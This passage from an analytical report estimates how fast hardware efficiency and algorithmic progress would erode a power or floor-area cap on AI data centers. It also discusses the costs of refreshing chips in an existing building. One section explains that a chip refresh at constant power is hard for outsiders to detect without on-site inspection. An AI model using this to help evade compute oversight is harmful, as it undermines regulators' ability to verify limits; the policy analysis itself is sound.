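| Colossus 1, September 2024 | 139 | 100,000 | 720 |
| Colossus 2, mid-2026 | 946 | 1,100,000 | 1,160 |
| Meta Hyperion, January 2028 (projected) | 1,676 | 3,700,000 | 2,200 |

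Computing capacity per unit of power grows about 1.4-fold a year over the whole period, and about 1.3-fold a year between the two Colossus sites, which already exist. The trend in the largest site at any given time looks similar. Epoch AI finds that its computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024 and estimates that its power has grown 2.3-fold a year, which implies that computing capacity per unit of power has grown about 1.4-fold a year.

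But these checks are partly circular, because for most sites Epoch AI calculates computing capacity from the site's power and the efficiency of the chips it thinks the owner uses. The two Colossus sites are exceptions, because xAI disclosed the type and number of chips. The figure for Hyperion mostly reflects which chips Epoch expects Meta to install.

A Rubin site's computing per megawatt can instead be estimated from rack figures. A Blackwell rack is as fast as 182 H100s and draws 120 kW, or about 1,520 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Colossus 2, which runs on Blackwell chips, reaches only 77% of that because the site also powers equipment outside the racks. A Rubin rack in the fast setting is as fast as 637 H100s and draws 230 kW, or about 2,770 H100-equivalents per megawatt. If a Rubin site also reaches 77% of its rack figure, it gets about 2,100, close to the projection for Hyperion.

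With the same utilization and 100-day run as in the earlier worked case, a gigawatt of such hardware could supply about 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP, compared with 3.5 × 10^27 for the hardware in Colossus 2.

The figure for Colossus 2 is uncertain. Epoch's capacity table is older than its power table and lists the site's level for July 2026 as a projection. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on November 5, already puts the site at 1.5 million H100-equivalents but gives no matching power figure. The ratio would have risen to about 1,590 H100-equivalents per megawatt if IT power was still 946 MW, or fallen to about 980 if xAI had already finished its planned expansion to 1,531 MW.

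Some sites are far below the trend. For New Carlisle, Epoch AI's projections imply only about 880 H100-equivalents per megawatt in March 2028, up from 760 two years earlier, a gain of 8% a year. The site uses Amazon's own Trainium chips, which are cheap for Amazon because it doesn't pay another chip designer's profit margin. Epoch estimates that the Trainium2 gives Amazon more than four times as much performance per dollar as an H100. A company with enough electricity can sensibly choose cheap chips over efficient ones. A binding power cap would change that choice, and New Carlisle could then add a lot of computing without more power.

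A hardware gain of 1.3 to 1.4 times a year therefore seems reasonable for most estimates. The made-up example in the previous section assumed that chip efficiency doubles every year, which is too fast. With the slower hardware gain and the example's fivefold algorithmic gain, g falls from 10 to between 6.5 and 7, and a cap with a compute gap of 100 lasts about 2.4 years instead of two.

### Where the gains come from and how long they can last

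Chu and colleagues break Rubin's 3.5-fold 8-bit speedup over Blackwell into three factors. Rubin has 1.4 times as many processing blocks, runs at 1.25 times the clock rate, and has twice as many circuits for low-precision multiplication in each block. But it also draws about 1.9 times as much power at full speed. Without the extra low-precision circuits, it would have been only 1.75 times as fast as Blackwell and slightly less efficient.

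Smaller transistors used to provide much of the gain in efficiency. They take less energy to switch, and more of them fit on a chip. Rubin has 60% more transistors than Blackwell and is made with a newer manufacturing process, yet its 16-bit efficiency at full power didn't improve. Nvidia instead put much of the extra circuitry into 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic.

Specialized circuits multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, so the chip uses less energy fetching instructions and moving data. Manufacturers can keep adding more of these circuits, but each one takes up room on the chip and is of little use unless memory can supply numbers fast enough.

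Lower precision saves energy because shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less data movement. Halving the length of the numbers has typically doubled the speed, and the steps from 32 to 16 to 8 bits have already happened. Nvidia lists a 4-bit training speed for its Rubin chip that is twice the chip's 8-bit speed. After 4 bits, only two halvings remain, to 2 bits and then to 1, and rounding errors grow with each halving.

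Blackwell chips are about twice as fast in 4-bit as in 8-bit arithmetic. If developers learn to do most of their frontier training in 4 bits, an existing Blackwell site could nearly double its useful speed through software alone. At a g of 6.7, a full doubling would shorten the lifetime of a power cap by about four months.

Memory and networking are improving more slowly than arithmetic. Nvidia was aiming to make Rubin's memory 2.75 times as fast as Blackwell's, but Chu and colleagues reported in February 2026 that suppliers were struggling to deliver that speed. Nvidia now lists about 2.4 times. Rubin's 8-bit arithmetic is 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell's, but its connections between chips are only twice as fast. Chips may therefore spend more time waiting for data, which would lower utilization and make the real gain smaller than the rated one.

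Reducing cooling and electrical losses offers the smallest gain. Pilz and colleagues assume that facility power in specialized AI data centers fell from 1.22 times IT power in 2019 to 1.10 times in 2025. Reaching the ideal ratio of 1 would add 10% to the power available for computing, or 20% to 40% at the higher ratios Epoch uses for peak power. This gain is available only once, and the owner benefits only if the cap is on facility power.

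The ultimate physical limit, set by thermodynamics, is much further away. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Rubin uses about 1.3 × 10^-13 joules per 8-bit operation. Even if each operation had to erase a thousand bits, a made-up figure for illustration, Rubin would still use about 45,000 times the minimum energy. If efficiency improved 1.34-fold a year, chips would take more than 35 years to reach that minimum.

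Ordinary transistors and wires need far more energy than this minimum to work reliably, so conventional chips will stop improving well before they reach it. For a cap that lasts only a few years, the more relevant risk to the trend is that the gains from low precision run out. If growth fell to the 5% a year seen in 16-bit work since the H100, a cap with a compute gap of 100 would last 2.8 years instead of 2.4, assuming the same made-up algorithmic gain.

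### Replacing the chips in an existing building

A capped site gains from better chips only if its owner installs them. Replacing a building's chips with newer ones is called a chip refresh. A ban on "upgrading" like the one in the moratorium bill may or may not cover it. Owners usually replace whole racks, because a new generation of chips comes with its own circuit boards, memory, connectors and network switches. They can do this row by row, so most of the site keeps running.

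The new racks are fairly quick to put together, but preparing the building for them is usually harder. Chu and colleagues report Nvidia's claim that a chip tray now takes five minutes to assemble instead of two hours.

Electrical distribution is one obstacle, because cables, breakers and power bars sized for a 120 kW rack can't feed a 230 kW one. Under a power cap, the site's total power stays the same. If all the IT power went to racks, 100 MW could supply about 830 Blackwell racks or 430 Rubin racks, so the owner would have to bring nearly twice the power to each of about half as many positions.

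Cooling can be a bigger problem. According to *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide from the server manufacturer 2CRSi, Rubin systems need liquid piped directly to the chips. A hall built for air cooling would need new pipes, pumps and heat exchangers. When Blackwell came out, many data centers couldn't handle racks above 100 kW, so Nvidia also sold a version that spread the 72 chips across two racks. Chu and colleagues say Nvidia offers no such version of Rubin. Owners of older halls could still buy smaller, eight-chip Rubin servers, which draw about 24 kW each but also need liquid cooling.

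A floor built for ordinary racks may also need reinforcement to hold Rubin racks, which each weigh about 4,000 pounds (1.8 metric tons), according to Hashrate Index. But Rubin racks can run on cooling water as warm as 45°C, so they don't need chillers in most climates. That leaves more power for chips if the cap counts the whole facility's power.

### The cost and timing of a refresh

A refresh replaces the hardware, which is the most expensive part of a data center. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware of Colossus 1 cost $7 billion, or about $25 million per megawatt of IT power. They also cite an estimate of $11.7 million per megawatt for the data center itself.

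If xAI had replaced all the original chips at Colossus 1 with Blackwell chips at the end of 2025, the 278 MW site would have gone from 200,000 to about 322,000 H100-equivalents, assuming Colossus 2's ratio of computing to power. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $26,000 in 2025 and estimates that the GB200 delivers 1.76 times as much performance per dollar, so one H100-equivalent of GB200 chips cost about $14,800. With the markups and discount that Pilz and colleagues use for servers and networking, the refresh would have cost about $8.2 billion.

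| Option | Cost | H100-equivalents added | Cost per H100-equivalent added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refresh the existing 278 MW site | $8.2 billion | 122,000 | $67,000 |
| Build a second 278 MW site and keep the first | $11.4 billion | 322,000 | $35,000 |

The second site is the better deal because the old chips keep working. Companies that can get more power therefore have little reason to scrap chips after a year or two. If a cap stops them from adding power at a site, a refresh there becomes much more attractive. The refresh may also cost less than the table suggests, because the owner could sell the old chips or move them to another permitted site. Improving price-performance helps too. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023.

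It is hard to predict from what owners do today how quickly they would replace their chips under a cap. Google's Papillion site had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and, by Epoch AI's estimate, still had 80,000 in May 2026. But Epoch infers the chips at most sites from their power and owner, so it could easily have missed a replacement.

Slow replacement delays the end of a cap but doesn't change the long-run growth rate. Suppose an owner replaces a quarter of a site's chips each year, and new chips become 1.34 times as efficient each year. On average, the site delivers about 60% of the computing it would with only the newest chips. At a g of 6.7, that puts the site a little over three months behind, but it still improves as fast as the chips do.

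If the owner instead replaces everything at once every four years, efficiency jumps 3.2-fold each time and stays flat in between. How long a cap keeps limiting frontier AI then depends heavily on when the next replacement happens.

### Colossus 1 and what outsiders can see

xAI brought Colossus 1 online in 122 days in a former appliance factory in Memphis, which shows how quickly an owner can convert an existing building. The site's equipment has changed since then.

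| Date | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 278 | 200,000 |
| July 2025 | 340 | 280,000 |
| September 2025 | 268 | 210,000 |
| November 2025 | 340 | 280,000 |

The equipment xAI added between February and July provided about 1,290 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with 720 for the original hardware, which is consistent with newer chips. Epoch doesn't explain the dip in September. xAI may have temporarily removed equipment, or the site's records may be incomplete. Power and computing capacity changed together, so this isn't an example of replacing chips at constant power, but it suggests that an owner can change a quarter of a large site's computing capacity within a few months.

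Replacing chips without increasing power use would be much harder for outsiders to spot. If the new chips give off as much heat as the old ones, the owner can keep the same cooling fans, substation and backup generators. A satellite image might show the trucks that deliver several hundred racks, but those trucks could just as well be carrying spare parts or storage equipment. Switching a hall from air to liquid cooling is more likely to leave traces, such as new outdoor equipment or a building permit.

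Inspectors inside the building could easily recognize a refresh from the racks and pipes, or from the chips' serial numbers. Without such inspections, verifying that a site obeys its power cap reveals little about how fast its computing capacity is growing.

### Why an area cap erodes faster

A cap on floor area allows the same efficiency gains and also lets each rack draw more power. New chips are faster partly because they use more power. Pilz and colleagues found that chips in leading systems became 1.6 times as fast each year, while those systems became only 1.34 times as efficient, so power per chip must have risen by about 20% a year.

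Suppose an owner fills a 1,000-rack hall with Blackwell hardware, then replaces that hardware two years later with Rubin racks in the fast setting.

| | Blackwell | Rubin under an area cap | Rubin under a power cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks | 1,000 | 1,000 | 522 |
| Power per rack | 120 kW | 230 kW | 230 kW |
| Total rack power | 120 MW | 230 MW | 120 MW |
| H100-equivalents in the racks | 182,000 | 637,000 | 332,000 |
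| Gain in computing speed | none | 3.5× | 1.8× |

The area cap lets computing speed grow 3.5-fold in two years, or about 1.9-fold a year. Under the power cap, it grows 1.8-fold over the same two years, or about 1.35-fold a year, and almost half of the floor stays empty.

With a compute gap of 100 and hardware gains alone, the power cap would last about 15 years and the area cap about seven. Adding the made-up fivefold algorithmic gain shortens these to 2.4 and 2.1 years, respectively. The choice between the two caps therefore matters most if algorithms improve slowly.

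If the hall had started with ordinary 10 kW racks instead, filling it with Rubin racks would have multiplied its power draw by 23, before counting any gain in efficiency.

Racks will probably get denser. Introl's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin breaks the GPU mold with 600-kilowatt racks* describes an Nvidia rack planned for 2027 that would draw 600 kW. Sun lists the rack's 8-bit speed as 5 × 10^18 FLOP per second, about 14 times that of a Blackwell rack. Computing per watt would be only 2.8 times as high, so most of the increase would come from putting five times as much power into each rack.

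An owner can't always fill the floor with the densest racks, because pumps, transformers and switchgear take up space too, and a larger grid connection can take years to get. If an area cap counts only indoor floor space, the space this equipment needs is only a small obstacle, because the owner can put much of it outside. Outsiders would have a good chance of noticing the growth, since a site that goes from 120 to 230 MW needs nearly twice as much cooling and a bigger power supply, and both usually show up in satellite images.

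## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

A capped site gains capability each year both from better chips and from developers finding ways to reach the same capability with less training compute. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, puts published estimates of the reduction in compute at 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The hardware gain is only 1.3- to 1.4-fold a year, so algorithmic efficiency probably matters more to how long a cap lasts, though its rate is certainly less well known. The estimates differ partly because the data are poor and partly because researchers measure different things.

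### Why nobody can read it off directly

Chip makers publish the speed and power of their products, but training methods have no equivalent data sheet, so researchers have to infer how good the methods are from the compute that different models needed.

The simplest way to measure how fast the compute needed for a capability falls is to pick an old result and find out how much compute it takes to match with newer methods. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) did this for AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. By 2019, developers could match its accuracy with 44 times less compute, and the paper estimated a halving time of 16 months. If the compute needed halves every h months, it falls by a factor of 2^(12/h) per year, or about 1.7 here.

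Even this measure depends on the target chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) warns that an easy target makes the gain look smaller, because early developers could have reached it just by adding some compute. The paper fits a statistical model instead of relying on one target, and estimates that the compute needed for the same kind of task halves every nine months, a 2.5-fold reduction each year.

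Directly comparing old and new methods for frontier language models would require training a model with the methods of several years ago and an enormous amount of compute, which nobody wants to pay for. Researchers instead rely on the models that developers have released. Newer models used more compute, better methods and better data all at once, and developers often don't disclose how much compute they used.

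*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual way of estimating algorithmic progress to the way economists measure technical progress. Economists work out how much growth extra labor and machines can explain and credit the rest to technology. Similarly, AI researchers work out how much improvement extra compute can explain and credit the rest to algorithms. If they misjudge the effect of compute, the error carries over into their estimate of algorithmic progress.

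### The historical baseline of threefold a year

The most widely cited estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. *Algorithmic progress in language models* compares how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection. It uses loss as its measure, the same quantity as the log-perplexity that OpenAI uses.

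They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss L from its number of parameters N and the number of word fragments D in its training data:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that remains however large the model and the data become. The other two terms shrink as N and D grow, and A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues then assumed that better methods make each parameter and each word fragment count for more by a constant percentage every year, and looked for the percentages that best fit the 231 models.

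Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, so savings in parameters and in data multiply. If developers needed half as many parameters and half as much data every 16.8 months, the compute they needed would halve every 8.4 months.

The central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability halves every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to a 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold fall each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives nearly the same range, 2- to 6-fold a year, from a 2024 study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), from October, still cites the 8.4-month estimate.

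The estimate covers only pretraining and stops in 2023, before developers started training models to reason at length. It also assumes that every developer's methods are equally good at any given date, which Anson Ho, the lead author, calls clearly false in a February 2026 newsletter article for Epoch AI. He reports Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the estimate. Newer data have also widened the 95% interval, to between 1.5- and 64-fold a year.

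### Sixfold a year from combined benchmarks

Loss on old Wikipedia text is a poor measure of whether a model can write software. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses test scores. Single benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so the paper combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. On this scale, GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65.

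They then related each model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from families of models that a developer trained in several sizes with the same methods and data, so differences within a family come from compute alone. Three generations of Meta's Llama models were suitable and gave an average k of 0.168.

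Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same improvement from compute alone would have taken e^(0.297/0.168), or about 5.9, times as much compute each year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell about sixfold a year.

The uncertainty is very large, as the results for each family show.

| Family used to find k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly reduction in compute | 95% interval |
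|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× | 2–10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× | 1–10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× | 7–50× |

Each family has only four models, so the headline figure depends on twelve models from one company. A low k implies fast algorithmic progress, because more of the improvement must then come from methods rather than compute. Ho and colleagues distrust the result for Llama 3.1 but found no good reason to drop it.

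Other methods give quite different rates from the same data. Estimating k from all models with known compute instead of from model families lowers the rate to 2.7-fold. A simple regression on compute and release date raises it to about 20-fold. Sixfold is a reasonable middle value, but it is not a measurement in the way that a chip's speed per watt is.

### Threefold a year from prices

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tracked the prices customers pay to run finished models. To get the price of running a model through a benchmark, they multiplied the number of word fragments it read and wrote by the price per fragment. They estimated that since April 2024, the price of reaching a given score had fallen 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on a set of competition mathematics problems.

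Competition and cheaper chips lower prices too. To exclude most of the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, so sellers can't charge much more than their costs. Prices for these models fell 4.6-fold a year on the science questions and 4.7-fold on the mathematics. Dividing by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware leaves declines of 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold a year. Epoch's estimate that chip performance per dollar rises 49% a year would give a similar 3.1-fold for both.

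The choice of models matters much more. These rates come from models that set a new record for score or price. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given score on the science questions fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than expected from cheaper hardware alone. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers had goals other than achieving benchmark scores cheaply. Before any adjustment for hardware, prices fell 31-fold a year in the top score group and 1.7-fold in the bottom one.

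The bigger problem for a facility cap is that this rate measures the cost of running a model, which can fall without any reduction in training compute. For example, a developer can train a small model for much longer than usual, so that it is cheap to run but takes a lot of compute to train. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, warns against taking comfort from the similar estimates that prices and text prediction give, about threefold a year, because they measure different things.

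### Sixteen- to sixtyfold a year for catching up

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute got much higher figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He used models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score, he picked the models that had reached it with less training compute than any model before them. He then plotted their compute on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fitted a line, whose slope is the rate of progress.

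Comparing the training compute and release dates of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba gives one estimate of the rate. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion word fragments, which took 6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (1.8 × 10^13) = 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher adds 10% for later training, bringing the total to 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. About seven and a half months later, Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which took 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP and scored higher.

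| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in compute | 8.6 × 10^24 / 7.8 × 10^23 | 11× |
| Time between the models | 7.5 / 12 | 0.625 years |
| Yearly reduction | 11^(1/0.625) | about 46× |

Compute fell about 11-fold in 7.5 months, a rate of about 46-fold a year. Because the newer model was also better, the compute needed to match the older model's score may have fallen even faster.

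Scher's lines mostly use more than two models, but the slopes still vary wildly.

| Score on the index | Models on the line | Period | Yearly reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 – September 2025 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | January – September 2025 | 26× |
| 40 | 6 | January – September 2025 | 16× |
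| 45 | 6 | February – September 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 2× |

The median over all of Scher's lines is 16-fold a year. The 60-fold figure is an average of the slopes, with weights he chose by judgment. Leaving out the line for a score of 45, which gives an absurd result, lowers the average from 57-fold to about 25-fold, so the median is the better summary.

Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given score falls can be extreme when an inefficient model reaches the score first and an efficient one follows soon afterwards. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. Extended to a full year, that pair alone would imply a 244 million-fold (5^12) fall. The gap arose because OpenAI used less compute than xAI for a similar result, not because it made fivefold progress in a month.

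A critic of Scher's post thought that Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which both used a great deal of compute for their performance, caused the high rates. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic still considered the method unreliable because the slopes vary so much with choices that shouldn't matter.

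Scher agreed that the exact number means little. He expected a 20-fold reduction over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2- to 200-fold. The critic accepted that threefold is too low for catching up. When asked for a forecast on one score, he or she expected a reduction of about 13-fold. The two disagreed much less about the likely numbers than about how far to trust the method.

Ho and colleagues had also tried this method, on their own capability scale, and got a median of about 10-fold a year, with results from 2- to 400-fold. They put it in an appendix because they trusted it less than their main method. Scher objects, fairly, that this method uses more models than the twelve behind their main estimate. But he and they both rely on Epoch's compute estimates, so any errors in those would affect both sets of results.

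### What the estimates are counting

In his review for Epoch AI, Ho's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability, including compute used after pretraining, falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold. He finds such a high rate puzzling because OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model released almost six years later, have fairly similar designs. At 10-fold a year, training would have become about a million times more efficient over that period.

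Changes to the network and the learning procedure seem to explain only a small part of this. Both models are Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Byrnes estimates that such changes have improved efficiency less than 10-fold since 2018, or roughly 30% a year. His estimate excludes the Transformer itself and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data.

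His estimate relies heavily on experiments by Gundlach's group at MIT. The group's summary, *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reports that most of the innovations the group tested reduced the compute needed by less than 10-fold in total, and that larger savings came from innovations whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (March 2026) puts algorithmic progress at about 1.6-fold a year when model size and data are held fixed.

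These low figures may miss much recent progress. A commenter on Byrnes's essay listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that the MIT experiments didn't cover, including a training procedure called Muon, which the commenter credits with a twofold saving. Gundlach replied that the experiments deliberately stop in 2023 and that several newer techniques are important. Byrnes, who says he has never trained a language model, first guessed a 3- to 5-fold improvement since 2018, then raised his guess to 10-fold after comments like these.

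Developers may also count better use of their chips as algorithmic progress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic gains were about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that this figure includes some double counting. Suppose a company adds chips, its utilization drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. The company might call that a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an outside observer would see more chips at the same utilization.

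A company's own figure for algorithmic progress may include gains from better utilization and from switching to 8-bit arithmetic on new chips. An estimate of a cap's lifetime already includes utilization in the conversion from megawatts to FLOP and 8-bit speed in the hardware gain, so using the company's figure could count both twice.

Ho finds better data the most convincing explanation for much of the gain. Developers used to train on web text with little selection. They now filter it carefully, pay experts to write examples and generate large amounts of text with other models. Surge AI, which sells training data, had over $1 billion in revenue in 2025. Companies probably wouldn't spend that much if better data didn't help.

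A small program called nanochat gives some idea of the proportions. It trains a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, whereas OpenAI's 2019 training run cost about $43,000. Byrnes roughly divides the 600-fold saving over seven years as follows:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5× |
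| Better data | 8× |

Algorithms and data together account for a factor of 40 in this breakdown, or about 1.7-fold a year. The individual factors are guesses, and GPT-2 is a weak target by today's standards, but the example shows that a total saving can be much larger than the part that belongs in the algorithmic term. For a cap, it matters little whether that part comes from algorithms or data, because a better data set helps a small site as much as a large one.

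Distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger "teacher" model, makes more of a difference. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. That is a saving of more than 30-fold only if the compute used to train the teacher is left out. A capped site can save compute this way if somebody else has already trained a stronger model.

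Developers rarely disclose distillation, so it is hard to tell how much of the measured progress comes from it. Ho and colleagues excluded the models they knew were distilled and estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of six a year. Including those models lowered the estimate to a factor of five, so known cases of distillation don't explain the result.

Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to teach models to reason through a problem at length before they answer. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought a roughly 10-fold gain on some science and mathematics tests. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since these models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

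Byrnes treats reasoning as a new kind of ability rather than a gain in efficiency. Some commenters disagreed, because a small model that reasons can match a larger one that doesn't. For a facility cap, reasoning does count as an efficiency gain, because a permitted site could train the small model but might be unable to train the large one.

Running the model then uses up part of the compute saved in training. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model in the worked example that took less compute to train, generated about 60 million word fragments to complete the index's tests, while its predecessor generated 8.5 million. Scher estimates that the tests cost about $38 with the newer model and $3.40 with the older one.

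Finally, developers may train models to do well on known benchmarks, which makes progress look too fast if the models aren't also more useful elsewhere. Developers have had more opportunity to do this with recent models. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks that leading developers report in their announcements with ones they don't. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, about as much as the frontier gains in two and a half months, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. This suggests that tuning to benchmarks is a modest problem, though the comparison can't detect tuning that raises scores equally on both groups.

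### Catch-up rates and frontier rates

Much of the apparent conflict between Scher's figures and the lower ones arises because his measure catching up, as his title indicates. A catch-up rate is how fast the compute needed to repeat an existing capability falls. A frontier rate is how much more the developers of the most capable models get from the same compute each year.

Catching up is usually easier than getting there first. Later developers can distill the first model or copy its published methods, and they know the goal is achievable. The first developer may also have used far more compute than necessary. DeepSeek-V3 outperformed Llama 3, the next best open model, with a tenth of its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

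*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that technical progress had its largest effects below the frontier, while frontier models improved mainly through compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold. Algorithmic improvements that all developers shared reduced the compute needed for a given capability by only 7.5-fold over the whole period. Developers differed by up to 61-fold in how much compute they needed for the same capability, so the most efficient company could get much more capability from a capped site than the average company could.

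The frontier rate is harder to measure, because it depends on what older methods would have achieved with today's compute. No single estimate fully isolates it, but the baseline of about threefold and the combined-benchmark figure of about sixfold come closest, since both are attempts to separate the effect of methods from that of compute. The threefold figure is probably too low for current models because it leaves out reasoning training.

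| Question about a capped site | Suitable rate | Central estimates per year |
|---|---|---|
| When can it repeat a capability that a larger site has already reached? | catch-up | 10- to 16-fold |
| When can it reach a capability that no model has yet? | frontier | 3- to 6-fold |
| How much cheaper does it become to run a model of fixed quality? | running cost, adjusted for hardware | about 3-fold |

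The true values could easily lie outside these central estimates. The made-up fivefold gain in the earlier examples is a reasonable rate for the frontier but too slow for catching up.

The rate at which the compute needed for a given capability falls matters most for low caps. A site with 20 MW of IT power would need about seven times the compute it can supply in 100 days to reproduce Grok 4 with 2025 methods. If the compute needed falls 10- to 16-fold a year, better methods alone would close that gap in eight to ten months. *The Closing Window* points out that legal limits on training compute would also have to keep falling as methods improve, and that dangerous models could eventually come within reach of small clusters that nobody monitors.

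How long a gigawatt cap keeps limiting frontier AI depends mostly on the frontier rate, because a permitted site can already repeat the largest training runs with published estimates. The cap's supporters want to prevent capabilities that no model has yet, so there is no stronger model to distill. If the cap applies in only one country, a larger site abroad could train such a model. Developers at capped sites could then learn from it, and the higher catch-up rate would apply.

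## Whether algorithmic gains continue under a cap

The estimates of algorithmic progress all come from years when developers' compute was growing rapidly. Frontier training compute grew about fivefold a year, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Under a power cap, the compute one site can put into a run of fixed length grows only with hardware efficiency, about 1.34-fold a year. If algorithmic gains depend on growing compute, they will be slower at a capped site than the frontier rate of three- to sixfold a year, and the cap will keep limiting AI for longer than that rate implies.

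Some methods save more compute in larger training runs, so developers who can't enlarge their runs miss part of the saving. Researchers also need compute to find and test new methods. A facility cap limits the size of a run on one site much more than it limits research, because a company can spread its experiments over many permitted sites.

### Methods that work better in larger runs

A method is scale-dependent if its advantage over an older method grows with the size of the training run. The best-studied example is the Transformer, which from 2017 replaced an older design, the long short-term memory network (LSTM). Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained both designs at a range of small sizes and fitted a curve to each. With L for the loss and C for training compute, the curves are:

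Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

The 1.9 is the loss that remains no matter how much compute a developer uses. The Transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows because its exponent is larger. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a Transformer.

| Transformer run (FLOP) | LSTM run with the same loss (FLOP) | Transformer's advantage |
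|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.5 × 10^17 | 15× |
| 10^18 | 9.1 × 10^19 | 91× |
| 10^20 | 5.4 × 10^22 | 540× |
| 10^22 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 3,200× |

The lower rows extrapolate far beyond the experiments, whose largest model had 29 million parameters. Across the table, each hundredfold increase in compute makes the Transformer's advantage about six times as large, without any new invention. A developer limited to 10^18 FLOP would gain a factor of 91 once, when it switched to Transformers, and nothing after that.

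The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which method is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers that share one improved design and grow with the historical trend in compute. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% each year, but they are always twice as efficient as standard Transformers, so the yearly gain against that baseline is zero.

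Algorithmic progress under a cap should be measured against the methods in use on the day the cap starts, because the compute gap is stated in terms of those methods. The growth in compute already includes any benefit they get from larger runs. Counting that benefit again as algorithmic progress would make the cap's lifetime look too short.

### How much of past progress depended on scale

To find out how often gains depend on scale, Gundlach and colleagues changed one component of a small Transformer at a time, such as the optimizer, which adjusts the parameters during training, or how the model tracks word order. Most changes saved less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped, so the combined gain was smaller than the individual gains implied. Multiplied together, they would make a modern Transformer 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM at this scale, but the measured figure was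 7.9. Switching four of the newer components back to older versions at once hardly changed how quickly the Transformer's loss fell as compute increased, so those improvements don't seem to depend on scale.

The researchers then extrapolated their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023, and estimated how much each source contributed to the gain since 2012.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Grows with scale? |
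|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to early Transformers | 352× | yes |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× | yes |
| Other improvements | 2.6× | treated as constant |
| Total | about 3,400× | |

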